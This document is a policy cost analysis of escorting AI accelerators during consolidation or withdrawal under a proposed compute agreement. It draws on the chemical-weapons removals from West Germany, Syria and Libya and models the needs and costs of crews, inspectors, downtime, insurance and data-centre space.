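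Between 26 July and 1 September 1990, truck convoys took the shells to a depot at Miesau, about 40 kilometres away by the shortest route. Special trains carried them on to the North Sea port of Nordenham from 12 to 19 September. Stars and Stripes (1990), the newspaper of the US forces, reported that a storm then delayed the two cargo ships because forecasters expected six-metre seas. The ships left on 22 September and reached the atoll on 6 November.

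Guarding was heaviest on the road. The first convoy had nearly 80 military vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Removing Nerve Gas From W. German Base*. Police helicopters followed it, and West German paramilitary squads stood in the fields and on the overpasses. The trucks varied their routes for security (Stars and Stripes, 1991). Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, reports that an American military police company guarded 28 convoys and that 80 West German police guarded the rail leg. GAO gives no such numbers, so they are less certain than the dates.

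The Army ordered roughly 6,000 airtight steel boxes for the shells and packed up to ten in each shipping container. If it used all the boxes and each truck carried one full container, the 28 convoys would have needed about 21 cargo trucks each. By that estimate, only about a quarter of the vehicles in the first convoy carried shells. The rest carried guards, medics, firefighters and people who monitored the air for leaks. Of these, a shipment of computers would need only the guards.

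At sea, Army guards travelled on both ships and a Navy guided-missile cruiser sailed with them. The ships refuelled at sea three times to avoid stopping at a port, which would have needed its own guards. GAO wanted the guards on board to be better able to repel a helicopter attack, but the Department of Defense declined, preferring to rely on the cruiser. No significant security incident occurred.

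GAO put the American bill at about $53 million, 26% over budget, plus $1.4 million to repair shipping containers. When the first convoy left, West Germany was to pay $31.2 million (Neth, 1990). The total is about $86 million before adjusting for inflation. GAO lists only $7.2 million of the German payment, which was spent on the steel boxes. The remaining $24 million, roughly, presumably paid for police, soldiers and transport, and is the closest figure to a cost for guarding the move on land. It excludes the American guards, whose cost GAO does not list separately.

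### Syria, 2013 to 2014

In August 2013 Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by one estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to rid Syria of its chemical weapons instead. On 27 September the UN Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, required Syria to be rid of its stock by the middle of 2014. The stock came to about 1,300 tonnes, according to CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says*.

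Syria said it could not afford a destruction plant, and no other country would let the most dangerous chemicals be destroyed on its soil. The OPCW therefore planned for trucks to bring the chemicals from 12 storage sites to the port of Latakia, where a Danish and a Norwegian cargo ship would collect them. Most of the worst chemicals would pass through an Italian port to the *Cape Ray*, an American ship fitted out to neutralise them at sea. Commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States would destroy the rest.

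About 1,170 tonnes left Syria, the sum of the quantities that Mauroni (2017) lists for each destruction site in *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria destroyed most of the rest of the 1,300 tonnes at home, mainly isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. The shipments filled 182 twenty-foot containers, according to *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation*, a UN and OPCW account of the sea leg. That is about nine containers for each of the 20 trips to the port.

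The trips began on 7 January 2014, and the removal repeatedly missed its deadlines. Most of the figures below come from Trapp (2015), *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, a review that the OPCW commissioned.

| Date by which everything was to be out | Who set it | What had left by about then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The original schedule | Two small loads |
| 31 March | The OPCW's planning group | About half |
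| 13 April | Syria | Up to 72%, including chemicals destroyed in Syria |
| 27 April | Syria's last deadline | 92% |
| No further date | | Everything, on 23 June |

The 72% comes from the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *72.3% of Syria's chemical materials are removed from or destroyed in country* (2014), which gives the figure as of 16 April, three days after the deadline.

### War or foot-dragging

Syria and Russia blamed the delays on the civil war, which made the roads dangerous. Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW, accused Syria of stalling, Arms Control Today reported. There is some evidence for both explanations. Fighting did stop the trucks for a time in the spring. After they restarted on 4 April, they moved about 43% of the chemicals in three weeks, or some 23 tonnes a day. At that rate, the whole stock could have reached Latakia in about seven weeks instead of 24. Syria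 had told the OPCW in February that it would need until the end of May, so it could evidently move the chemicals much faster than it had offered to. Safer roads may explain part of the increase, but outside pressure had also been growing for two months.

The last 8% of the chemicals is better evidence for the Syrian account. All of it was at one site that the trucks could not reach. The government flew packing material there on chartered aircraft in mid-May, and the chemicals came out five weeks later.

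### Who guarded the Syrian convoys

Russia, the United States and China provided equipment for packing and transport, but the OPCW's plan left Syria responsible for doing both. The Syrian army therefore presumably escorted the shipments, while fighting a war along some of the same roads. Using foreign troops would have been a much larger undertaking, since American officials had estimated in 2012 that seizing and securing the chemical sites would take 50,000 to 75,000 people.

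Syria's soldiers could not be relied on to guard the chemicals against their own government, so the OPCW checked the chemicals at both ends of the journey. Its inspectors oversaw packing and loading at the storage sites, checked each load when it reached Latakia, and screened a random sample of the chemicals with a hand-held instrument before the ships took them. They left the full laboratory analysis until the chemicals were abroad. Where fighting kept inspectors away from a site, they relied on sealed video cameras that recorded their own position by satellite.

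This is essentially the count at both ends that supporters of graded escorts propose for AI chips, and it seems to have worked. Trapp concludes that the combined records gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any declared material. But the inspectors could follow only what Syria had declared, so even perfect transport records could not show that the declaration was complete. In 2015 they found traces of ingredients for sarin and VX at an undeclared military research site, and some analysts suspect that Syria held back 10 to 15% of its stock, as Mauroni reports.

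The international presence on land was small. The OPCW and the UN set up a Joint Mission in October 2013, and the UN was responsible for its security arrangements and logistics (OPCW (2013)). The first team had 19 people. Others came only when there was work for them, partly to limit the number of people in danger. Every OPCW employee who went was a volunteer.

### Warships and money

The Danish and Norwegian ships, the *Ark Futura* and the *Taiko*, waited at Cyprus and called at Latakia about 20 times. Each call lasted a few hours, during which the port stopped all other work. China, Denmark, Norway, Russia and Britain sent warships to escort the two ships, and Italy and Germany later guarded the *Cape Ray*. The escort was large for the cargo, since an average trip to the port brought fewer than ten containers.

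Keeping ships waiting was expensive. The *Cape Ray* reached Spain on 13 February with 36 civilian sailors and more than 60 technical specialists, but it had no chemicals to destroy until July. Destroying them took 42 days. *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation* records that the sea operation cost far more than governments had expected when they volunteered. At least one had to request more money several times. The *Taiko* left for Finland and the United States on 5 June, before the last chemicals had arrived, so a load of hydrogen fluoride meant for Texas had to go to Britain on the *Ark Futura* instead.

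Nobody has published a full account of the cost. Mauroni cites one estimate of $400 million to $500 million and lists the items that he could trace:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Building and testing the American neutralisation equipment | 35 |
| Money from the US chemical weapons destruction programme | 60 |
| American aid for training, equipment and medicines | 150 |
| OPCW contracts with two commercial waste plants | 50 to 55 |
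| Total | about 300 |

The largest item paid for much besides the removal, including equipment for border guards in Jordan and Turkey. If the higher estimate is right, $100 million to $200 million remains for running the ships, the naval escorts and everything else.

Thirty countries and the European Union paid into the OPCW's two Syria funds, and the one for destruction had received just over €50 million by September 2015. A separate UN fund covered non-military vehicles, drivers, fuel, food and port fees for the removal. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical disarmament, the UN fund had received about $7 million by early 2014, and Japan had promised another $9 million. Even if the UN spent all $16 million, transport cost less than $14,000 per tonne removed, not counting the donated ships, the equipment given in kind and the Syrian soldiers.

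The naval escort must have cost several times as much. If each of the five countries kept one warship on escort duty for the 168 days between the first and last truck, at an assumed $100,000 a day, the escort would have cost $84 million. The daily rate is a guess, but whatever the true figure, most of the cost would have come from the delay. If the convoys had kept up their April pace throughout, the same five ships would have cost about $25 million.

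### Libya, 2016

Libya had destroyed its most dangerous chemical weapons at home by 2013, but about 500 tonnes of precursors, the ingredients for such weapons, remained in the desert near Jufra. By 2016 the country had rival governments and an Islamic State force on the coast, and foreign governments wanted the chemicals out before a militia or terrorist group could seize them (Davenport 2016, *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*).

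The removal of Libya's last chemical weapons stocks was quick and drew little attention. In August 2016, Denmark offered a container vessel, a support ship and 200 staff (The National, *Libya says last chemical weapons stocks shipped out*). Danish forces loaded 23 tanks of chemicals, a much simpler load than 100,000 shells, at the port of Misrata on 27 August, and a British warship was to escort the cargo through the Mediterranean (DW). The chemicals had reached a German state-owned plant at Munster by 8 September (The Local, *Libya's last chemical weapons reach Germany for destruction*, 2016).

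Before that, special containers had to travel several hundred kilometres by road from Jufra to the coast. The OPCW would not discuss operational details, and the size of the convoy is not public. Libya Herald's *Last chemical weapons out of the country* (2016) says the guards appear to have come from Bunyan Marsous, a coalition of militias, mostly from Misrata, then fighting Islamic State in the coastal city of Sirte. The foreign contingent could stay small because an armed group with an interest in the removal already controlled the coastal end of the road.

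The total cost does not appear to be public. If we assume that each of the 200 Danish staff cost $1,000 a day for a month, together they would have cost $6 million, or $12,000 per tonne of chemicals, excluding the cost of ships.

### Cost and pace compared

| | West Germany, 1990 | Syria, 2014 | Libya, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals moved (tonnes) | 395, inside shells | about 1,170 | about 500 |
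| Days of road convoys | 38 | 168 | Not public |
| Tonnes a day by road | 10 | 7 | Not public |
| First departure to last delivery | 104 days | 195 days | 13 days, from the port |
| Tonnes a day over that time | 4 | 6 | 38 |
| Reported cost | $86 million | $400 to $500 million | Not public |
| Cost per tonne | $220,000 | $340,000 to $430,000 | Not public |
| Does the cost include destruction? | No | Yes | |

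The costs per tonne are not adjusted for inflation. American prices are now about 2.5 times their 1990 level and 1.4 times their 2014 level, so the German move would cost roughly $540,000 a tonne today, and the Syrian one between $480,000 and $600,000. The similarity is a coincidence, because the totals cover different things. The German figure includes a 45-day voyage around Cape Horn but no destruction, while destruction was probably the larger part of the Syrian cost.

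The German figure also depends on whether the tonnes are of nerve agent or of whole shells, which the trucks had to carry and of which the agent was only a small part. If a shell weighs between 45 and 90 kilograms, depending on its calibre, the 100,000 shells weighed 4,500 to 9,000 tonnes. Measured by shell weight, the cost falls to between $10,000 and $19,000 a tonne, and the convoys' pace rises to between 120 and 240 tonnes a day. Shell weight is the better measure for comparison with server racks, since freight companies charge for everything on the truck.

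The guards' share is harder to estimate. In West Germany, Bonn spent $24 million on things other than steel boxes, which is 28% of the total, but some of that must have paid for trains and roadworks. In Syria, the guess of $84 million for warships would be about a fifth of the total. Neither share includes every guard, but in both cases most of the money seems to have gone on preparing, carrying or destroying the chemicals.

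### What set the speed

Politicians set the deadlines before anybody had worked out how to meet them. Trapp notes that the September 2013 decision contained no detailed plan, and that much of the information needed to write one was missing. The first Syrian truck reached Latakia 102 days after that decision. The MIRI draft would require every covered cluster to be at its new site by day 120.

Preparation took longer still in West Germany, where 16 months passed between the decision to hurry and the first convoy. The Army had trucks but lacked approved containers. At least 80% of its 4,200 ammunition containers did not meet international safety standards, and six Army workshops had to refurbish 315 of them. More than 1,500 of the new steel boxes failed their first inspection. Congress had also capped spending on the move until the incinerator on Johnston Atoll was shown to work on live agent,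 so the money for boxes ran out in April 1990 and the contractor stopped work. Production resumed in May because the West German government agreed to pay. The last boxes arrived on 22 August, 13 days before the last shells were due to leave.

Syria had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Its packing material was due to start arriving only in December 2013, and Syrian staff had trained to use it only the week before. Some containers leaked, and workers had to repack them. AI chips don't need airtight boxes, but an agreement that forced 21,000 owners to order crates at once could cause a shortage like the Army's.

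Secure roads were the other constraint, and more money would have done little to provide them. In West Germany the police controlled the whole route, so the convoys kept to their timetable for five weeks. In Syria the OPCW could not send its own trucks, hire its own guards or choose when a convoy left. Governments at the maritime workshop complained afterwards that the Syrian authorities should have been more accountable at several stages, especially the packing. But foreign governments relied mainly on diplomatic pressure to hurry Syria, and ships from five navies had to wait at sea in the meantime.

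Inspectors were also a bottleneck. The OPCW is a small organisation, and the Syrian mission, which involved only 12 storage sites and one port, took priority over its routine inspections in other countries. The OPCW had to delay or cancel some of those inspections and hire outside inspectors to cover the rest, and Trapp found that people with the right experience were not always available.

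## Escort crews, time and total cost

Inspectors had to cover 12 storage sites in Syria. To move the small AI clusters, they would have to visit about 21,000 sites, and governments that wanted guards on the road would also have to find crews.

### From chips to crews

The number of crews takes three steps to work out:

1. Loads = accelerators moved ÷ accelerators per truck
2. Convoys = loads ÷ trucks per convoy
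3. Crews needed at once = (convoys × days per trip) ÷ (days in the campaign × share of days a crew is available)

A trip lasts from the moment the crew leaves its base until it is ready to leave again. Availability accounts for rest, training and vehicle repairs. A crew that works five days a week is available 71% of the time.

Suppose governments move 2 million accelerators, 400 to a truck, in convoys of three trucks. That makes 5,000 loads and about 1,670 convoys. If each trip takes one crew four days, the convoys need about 6,670 crew-days. At 70% availability, each crew can work 84 days of a 120-day campaign, so the campaign needs about 80 crews. If each crew has 12 guards, perhaps four in each of three vehicles, that is about 950 guards.

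Daily traffic also implies a total of 80 crews. About 14 convoys leave each day and each is away for four days, so 56 are on the road at any time. Crews on the road are 70% of all crews, and 56 divided by 0.7 is 80.

This is an average, and owners facing a deadline tend to wait until near the end. If half the convoys left in the last 30 days, that month would need about 160 crews. Armed guards also can't easily cross borders, so each country would need at least one crew of its own, even for a few convoys.

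### Crews for the four cases

The table uses the working chip counts from earlier. It assumes that small clusters travel as servers on pallets, 416 accelerators to a truck, and that chips from larger sites travel in full cabinets, 640 to a truck. The other assumptions are the same as in the example. The figures in brackets come from the low and high chip counts.

| Case | Truckloads | Convoys | Crews, 120 days | Guards, 120 days | Crews, two years | Guards, two years |
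|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-cluster | 4,300 | 1,440 | 69 (27 to 156) | 820 | 11 | 140 |
| Mid-size | 8,900 | 2,950 | 141 (71 to 263) | 1,690 | 23 | 280 |
| Withdrawal of China | 6,250 | 2,080 | 99 (74 to 149) | 1,190 | 16 | 200 |
| Withdrawal of the United States | 28,100 | 9,380 | 446 (372 to 521) | 5,360 | 73 | 880 |
| Whole-stock | 40,600 | 13,500 | 645 (546 to 744) | 7,740 | 106 | 1,270 |

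The MIRI draft allows twelve months for a withdrawal, so neither deadline fits. Over a year, China would need about 33 crews and the United States about 147, just to take the chips to a port or airport. The receiving country would need about as many crews again to take them inland, and the crossing itself would be a large job. China's 4 million accelerators would fill about 850 large freighter aircraft if they travelled as servers.

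China's count is also the least certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, to within a factor of ten, and its total includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' total at only 1.16 million at the end of 2025, about 6% of the world's stock at the time. If China's share is about 6% rather than the 10% used here, a 120-day withdrawal would need about 57 crews instead of 99.

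The two-year figures assume that the number of chips to move stays the same. In the small-cluster case, that number might grow by about a sixth in the first year, which would require two more crews.

### Collecting from thousands of small sites

The table also assumes full trucks, which is optimistic for small clusters. The average site has about eleven servers, so a truck would have to stop at five sites to fill up, and a convoy of three trucks at about 15. If a crew can manage three stops a day, collection takes five days. Driving to the data centre, unloading and returning might take three more. An eight-day trip doubles the number of crews needed to 137, or about 1,650 guards.

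Sending the trucks out singly would work better, because in a three-truck convoy two trucks and the whole crew wait while technicians load the other. A single truck with four guards would finish its round in four to five days. The campaign would need about 240 of these smaller crews, or about 950 guards, which is close to the number in the table. Convoys save guards only if one crew can protect three trucks as well as it can protect one, so that each truck doesn't need its own four guards.

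The simplest plan, a separate truck for each site, is the most expensive. Each truck would carry about 86 accelerators, roughly a fifth of a full load. Even if trucks from neighbouring sites travelled together in threes, the campaign would need 332 crews and about 4,000 guards.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the small-cluster case and leaves the others as they were, starting from 69 crews.

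| Input | Working value | Range tried | Crews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the campaign | 120 | 730 to 60 | 11 to 137 |
| Accelerators per truck | 416 | 832 to 86 | 34 to 332 |
| Trucks per convoy | 3 | 6 to 1 | 34 to 206 |
| Accelerators moved | 1.8 million | 0.7 to 4.1 million | 27 to 156 |
| Days per trip | 4 | 2 to 8 | 34 to 137 |
| Availability | 70% | 90% to 50% | 53 to 96 |

The campaign's length has the widest effect, with a twelvefold difference between the ends of its range. The range includes a 60-day figure because declarations, notice and approval would all have to come before the trucks could start. If that preparation took half of the MIRI draft's 120 days, crews would have 60 days to do all the driving.

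A longer campaign needs fewer guards at once but about the same number of guard-days, so the wage bill hardly changes. It does save money on recruitment and training. A government could probably borrow 820 police officers for four months, though their normal duties would suffer. Over two years it could do the work with a permanent unit of 140, who would get better at it.

The next input is the number of accelerators per truck, which affects both the cost and the number of crews. Stacking pallets two high would halve the workload, so sturdy crates are a cheap substitute for guards. The chip count is the only input listed that planners can neither choose nor test in advance.

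Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate errors compound quickly. If three inputs were each 50% higher than planned, the operation would need more than three times as many crews.

Crew size doesn't affect the number of crews needed, but the number of guards to hire depends equally on both. Crews of four would need about 275 guards in total, and crews of 20 nearly 1,400.

### The price of an escort

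At an assumed $1,000 per guard-day, 12 guards on a four-day trip cost $48,000, or $40 per accelerator for a convoy carrying 1,200. The $1,000 has to cover pay, overtime, hotels, equipment and supervision. It is about three-quarters of what the American nuclear transport office spends per employee per working day on pay, travel and other staff expenses, and about a third of what the office spends once vehicles and training are included. It is nearly four times the daily wage of an American truck driver, who earned just over $1,300 a week in early 2026, according to the American Transportation Research Institute's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026).

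The trucks cost much less than the guards. Running a truck cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, including fuel and the driver (ATRI 2026). The average truck covered 85,991 miles that year, or about 940 miles every four days, so 1,000 miles is a reasonable distance for one trip. Three trucks would cost about $7,000 in total. Three escort vehicles would cost another $7,000 at the same rate, which is probably too high for lighter vehicles.

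Inspectors are the other expense. Suppose two travel with every convoy, and another spends a day at each small site checking serial numbers and watching technicians pack the servers. At larger sites, suppose one inspector can check 100 servers a day. At $1,500 a day each, including flights and hotels, the totals are as follows.

| Case | Guards ($ million) | Inspectors ($ million) | Trucks and escort vehicles ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Per accelerator |
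|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-cluster | 69 | 49 | 20 | 138 | $77 |
| Mid-size | 142 | 72 | 41 | 255 | $54 |
| Withdrawal of China | 100 | 33 | 29 | 162 | $40 |
| Withdrawal of the United States | 450 | 146 | 131 | 727 | $40 |
| Whole-stock | 650 | 239 | 190 | 1,079 | $42 |

Small clusters cost nearly twice as much per accelerator as large ones, mostly because of the inspectors. The small-cluster case requires 32,500 inspector-days, which would occupy about 390 inspectors over 120 days. Site visits account for 21,000 of those inspector-days, regardless of the number of trucks. The campaign would need about 130 inspectors at the low estimate of 6,800 small clusters and about 1,000 at the high estimate of 58,000. Inspectors also need more technical training than guards, so a shortage of inspectors would probably delay the campaign before a shortage of guards did.

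The $1,000 rate is also based on the government paying only for days on the road. If the government hired the guards for the whole campaign and paid them on rest days too, the small-cluster guard bill would rise from $69 million to $99 million. At the nuclear office's full rate of $2,900 a day, the bill would be $201 million.

### Rent lost while the chips are offline

An accelerator earns nothing while it is in a truck, so its rental price shows roughly what the interruption costs. In August 2026 an H100 rented for close to $3 an hour, up from just under $2 in January, according to Silicon Data figures in the Russian press report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The newer B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80. The cloud company Nebius charges more for on-demand rentals, and raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud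 Operator Hikes Prices*.

Long contracts have followed the same trend. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026).

Suppose a small cluster is offline for two weeks, counting packing, travel, reinstallation and testing, and its owner would otherwise have used it 70% of the time. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the owner loses about $700 of computing per H100. For 1.8 million accelerators, the loss is about $1.3 billion, or 18 times the cost of the guards. Guarding an H100 for the whole trip costs about $38, which is less than 13 hours of rent.

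A cluster might be offline for longer than two weeks. For the university with 1,000 H100s, packing and installation would stretch the move to nearly four weeks. Owners could shorten this downtime by moving a few cabinets at a time, but that would require more trips and more crews.

An extra day of waiting costs about $50 per accelerator at these prices, which is more than the guards cost. The 14 days' notice need not cost anything, since owners can keep their machines running until the crew is due. But once technicians have unplugged the servers, a delay caused by a late crew or withdrawn approval from the secretariat quickly costs more than the escort. Hiring fewer crews would therefore save money only if owners could still trust the pickup date.

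The agreement may change these prices. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips and probably lower rents, but rents could rise if consolidation kept many chips offline at once. If each chip were down for two weeks, spread evenly over 120 days, about 210,000 accelerators would be offline at any time. That is less than 1% of the world's stock, too few to affect the market much.

Withdrawal is far more expensive because most of the chips would go into storage. Chinese rents are somewhat lower. An eight-chip H100 server in the Shanghai region rents for up to 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's Chinese market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At an assumed seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.10 an hour for each chip. If slower chips earn rent in proportion to their speed, China's 3 million H100-equivalents would lose about $38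 billion in rent in a year at 70% use, compared with $100 million for guards.

### Packing and insurance

Packing takes more labour than guarding. If two people take an hour and a half to pack each server and the same to unpack it, 225,000 servers would need 1.35 million hours of labour, or $101 million at an assumed $75 an hour. Crates that can protect a 130-kilogram machine would cost another $112 million at a guessed $500 each. The labour and crate estimates are the least certain figures in the total, though either would have to be several times too low to come close to the lost rent.

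Ordinary truck insurance would not cover loads like these. The average trucking company paid 10.6 cents a mile for liability and cargo insurance in 2025, according to ATRI, or $106 for a 1,000-mile trip. A truckload of H100 servers is worth $10 million to $15 million when new. Assuming a premium of 0.25% of the cargo's value, cargo insurance would cost about $31,000 per truckload.

The one published rate to compare this with is for a different risk, war in the Gulf. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, cites an estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of cover after fighting began with Iran. That implies an earlier price of about 0.26% of the insured value. A truck on a peaceful motorway faces theft and rough handling, not drones, so its true premium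 could be several times higher or lower.

Whether to insure used servers at the new price is also debatable. Depreciation would put their value well below that, but rising rents suggest the market values them more highly. SMM reports that a complete H100 server was offered in China for 3.4 million yuan, or about $490,000, but warns against relying on a single quote. Insuring the small clusters at 0.25% of $30,000 per accelerator would cost $135 million.

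### Room at the receiving end

The servers also need data centres with enough power to run them. Epoch AI lists the H100's rated power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, as 700 watts. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because processors, networks and cooling also use electricity. That makes 1,400 watts per H100, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,500 watts in a worked example. At 1,500 watts, 1.8 million H100s need 2.7 gigawatts. Older A100s would need less and Blackwell chips more.

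Building that much space would cost far more than everything else combined. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt for the building, power supply and cooling, excluding servers, 2.7 gigawatts would cost $32 billion, or $18,000 per accelerator. That is more than half the per-chip price of a new H100 server.

Building new data centres would also take too long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. OpenAI took 13 months to switch on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, which was exceptionally fast. A country with 120 days to consolidate its chips could use only buildings that already exist or are nearly finished.

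Space in those buildings is in demand. S&P Global Energy reports an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the servers that chipmakers expect to ship. If old H100s displaced new chips, the new chips' owners would lose income during the wait. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its lifetime, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Displacing 2.7 gigawatts of new chips for a year could therefore cost up to about $15 billion, minus whatever the H100s earned there.

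New chips also earn more from the same electricity. Per kilowatt, a Blackwell chip earns about $2.75 an hour and an H100 about $2. The Blackwell figure is based on an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a 100-megawatt site full of these chips takes in nearly $200 million a month. The Abilene site ran about 100,000 Blackwell chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 50,000. Each chip would therefore earn up to $4,000 a month, or roughly $5.50 an hour, in line with the rental price of a B200.

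Some of this cost would disappear under an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft. Companies now using thousands of chips to train larger models would have to stop, and they could switch off their oldest chips to make room. Chipmakers would probably sell fewer new chips, which would leave half-built data centres in need of tenants. Space might then cost little, but nobody can be sure before the agreement takes effect, and the training ban would have to start before trucks begin moving the chips.

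A withdrawal would run into the same limit on a larger scale. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's H20 are each rated at 400 watts. If a whole data centre draws twice that per chip, China's 4 million accelerators would need about 3.2 gigawatts abroad. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts 15 million H100-equivalents at more than 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, the American stock would need about 15 gigawatts.

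### Guards as a share of the bill

| Small-cluster case | Per accelerator | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | $38 | $69 million |
| Inspectors | $27 | $49 million |
| Trucks and escort vehicles | $11 | $20 million |
| Dismantling and reinstallation | $56 | $101 million |
| Crates | $63 | $112 million |
| Insurance | $75 | $135 million |
| Two weeks' lost rent | $706 | $1,270 million |
| New powered space, if governments have to build it | $18,000 | $32,000 million |

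The total cost is about $1.8 billion if governments don't have to build the new space. Guards account for 4% of that, and guards, inspectors and vehicles together account for 8%. If governments did have to build the space, all escort costs would be less than 0.5% of the total.

The share is higher for chips that have no further use. An owner who sends old accelerators for destruction loses no rent, doesn't have to build space for them and has little reason to buy insurance or good crates. Most of the remaining cost is for people to count and guard the chips. Loose modules also take up much less space, and a truck can carry 1,560 of them. But crews still have to visit every site, and at three stops a day, 21,000 sites take 7,000 crew-days. At $12,000 a crew-day, the guards would cost at least $84 million, even if the chips filled only about 1,150 trucks.

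Guards could also become a large expense in the ordinary case if two assumptions failed together. If each site needed a separate truck and guards travelled in threes, they would cost $336 million. If they were also trained and equipped to the standard of the American nuclear office, they would cost nearly $1 billion, three-quarters as much as the rent lost to downtime. Either change alone would leave the cost of guards well below the cost of downtime.

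A government would pay for the guards and inspectors, while the owners would lose the rent unless they were compensated. A finance ministry that had to find $138 million might see the escort as the policy's main cost, even though the owners would lose nine times as much.

### Beside nuclear and chemical operations

The small-cluster campaign would move far more weight, in far more convoys, than any of the earlier operations with published figures.

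| Operation | Cost | Guards and other staff | Tonnes | Convoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI clusters, 120 days | $138 million | 820 guards, 390 inspectors | 38,000 | 1,440 |
| US nuclear transport, 2026 | $318 million, without the new trailer | 502, including office staff | Not public | Not public; perhaps 200 to 400 |
| Gorleben nuclear waste, 2010 | Roughly €100 million in police time | About 20,000 police | 1,300 | 1 train |
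| West German chemical shells, 1990 | $86 million then, about $215 million now | Not public in full | 4,500 to 9,000 | 28 |
| Syrian chemicals, 2014 | $400 to $500 million then, $560 to $700 million now | Not public | 1,170 | 20 |

The American nuclear office's budget is a poor comparison for the chip estimate, because it pays for a permanent force and the estimate covers only days of work. A government that hired 820 guards at the office's running cost of $634,000 per employee would spend $520 million in the first year, nearly eight times the wage bill in the estimate, but it could use the force again, for example to guard new chips on their way from the factory. The cost also depends heavily on the standard of protection. If each chip convoy cost as much as a nuclear one, $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the campaign would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion.

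The police sent about 24 times as many people to protect one train to Gorleben as the whole chip campaign would need. They were there because of protesters, and chip trucks would probably attract few, though an agreement that took computers away from universities and companies could be unpopular. If one convoy in a hundred needed 400 officers, as the quietest nuclear transports to Ahaus did this summer, those 14 convoys would take 5,600 officers for a day. At the €60 an hour used earlier, ten-hour shifts would cost about €3.4 million, which the campaign could easily afford.

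Weight is the most misleading measure. The chip escort would cost about $3,600 per tonne, less than a hundredth of the cost per tonne in Syria. But the Syrian total also covers the ships and the destruction of the chemicals, and a tonne of servers is much easier to handle than a tonne of sarin ingredients. The number of guards needed depends on the number of separate trips, and weight is a poor guide to that number.

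Convoys are a better measure, but they differ in size. At an estimated 21 cargo trucks per convoy, the whole West German move took about 590 truckloads. The small clusters would take about 4,300, seven times as many, at 36 a day instead of 15. The West German convoys all ran from one starting point to one destination, with police along the whole road. The chip shipments would start from 21,000 addresses in many countries, and no police force could line all those roads, so each crew would have to rely on its own guards until help arrived.

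## Which shipments would justify an escort

Guards would be a small part of the cost of moving AI chips, but trained crews would be scarce, so a government would need a way to decide which loads get an escort.

### A rule and three loads

An escort is worth sending if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose p₀ is the chance of losing a load that travels alone, p₁ the chance of losing it with an escort, H the harm the loss would do, and C the cost of the escort. The rule is to send an escort when

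(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

The cost is the easiest part. Four guards on a four-day trip, with a vehicle, come to about $18,000 at the rates used earlier.

Thieves appear to take roughly 0.08% of the AI hardware bound for American data centres, by value. Overhaul, a freight-security company, puts losses of AI hardware cargo in 2026 at more than $150 million, according to Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров*. If sales continued at the rate of the first half of the year, about 6 million accelerators, worth some $180 billion, went to American data centres in the first three quarters. The chance of losing a valuable truckload could be several times higher than 0.08%, since thieves choose their targets and victims may not report every theft.

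The harm can mean the market value of the load or the computing capacity that ends up in the wrong hands. The two measures rank loads differently, as three examples show:

- a truck with 12 GB300 racks
- a truck with 52 old servers, each with eight A100s, at an assumed $2,500 per chip (a quarter of the 2023 price)
- a van with four new DGX B300 servers, or 32 GPUs, at about $550,000 a server, the American price in Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*

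The harm a stolen load could do depends partly on how soon a thief could use it for something the MIRI draft forbids. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run needs approval and monitoring, and two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴. A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already released many of those models publicly, so a thief could start from one and reach the lower limit in a tenth of the time.

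| | Truck of GB300 racks | Truck of A100 servers | Van of B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 864 | 416 | 32 |
| Market value | $42 million | $1 million | $2.2 million |
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 2,160 | 130 | 80 |
| Time to 10²³ operations | 13 hours | 9 days | 15 days |
| Time to 10²⁴ operations | 5 days | 90 days | 146 days |
| Fall in the chance of loss that would repay an $18,000 escort | 0.04% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

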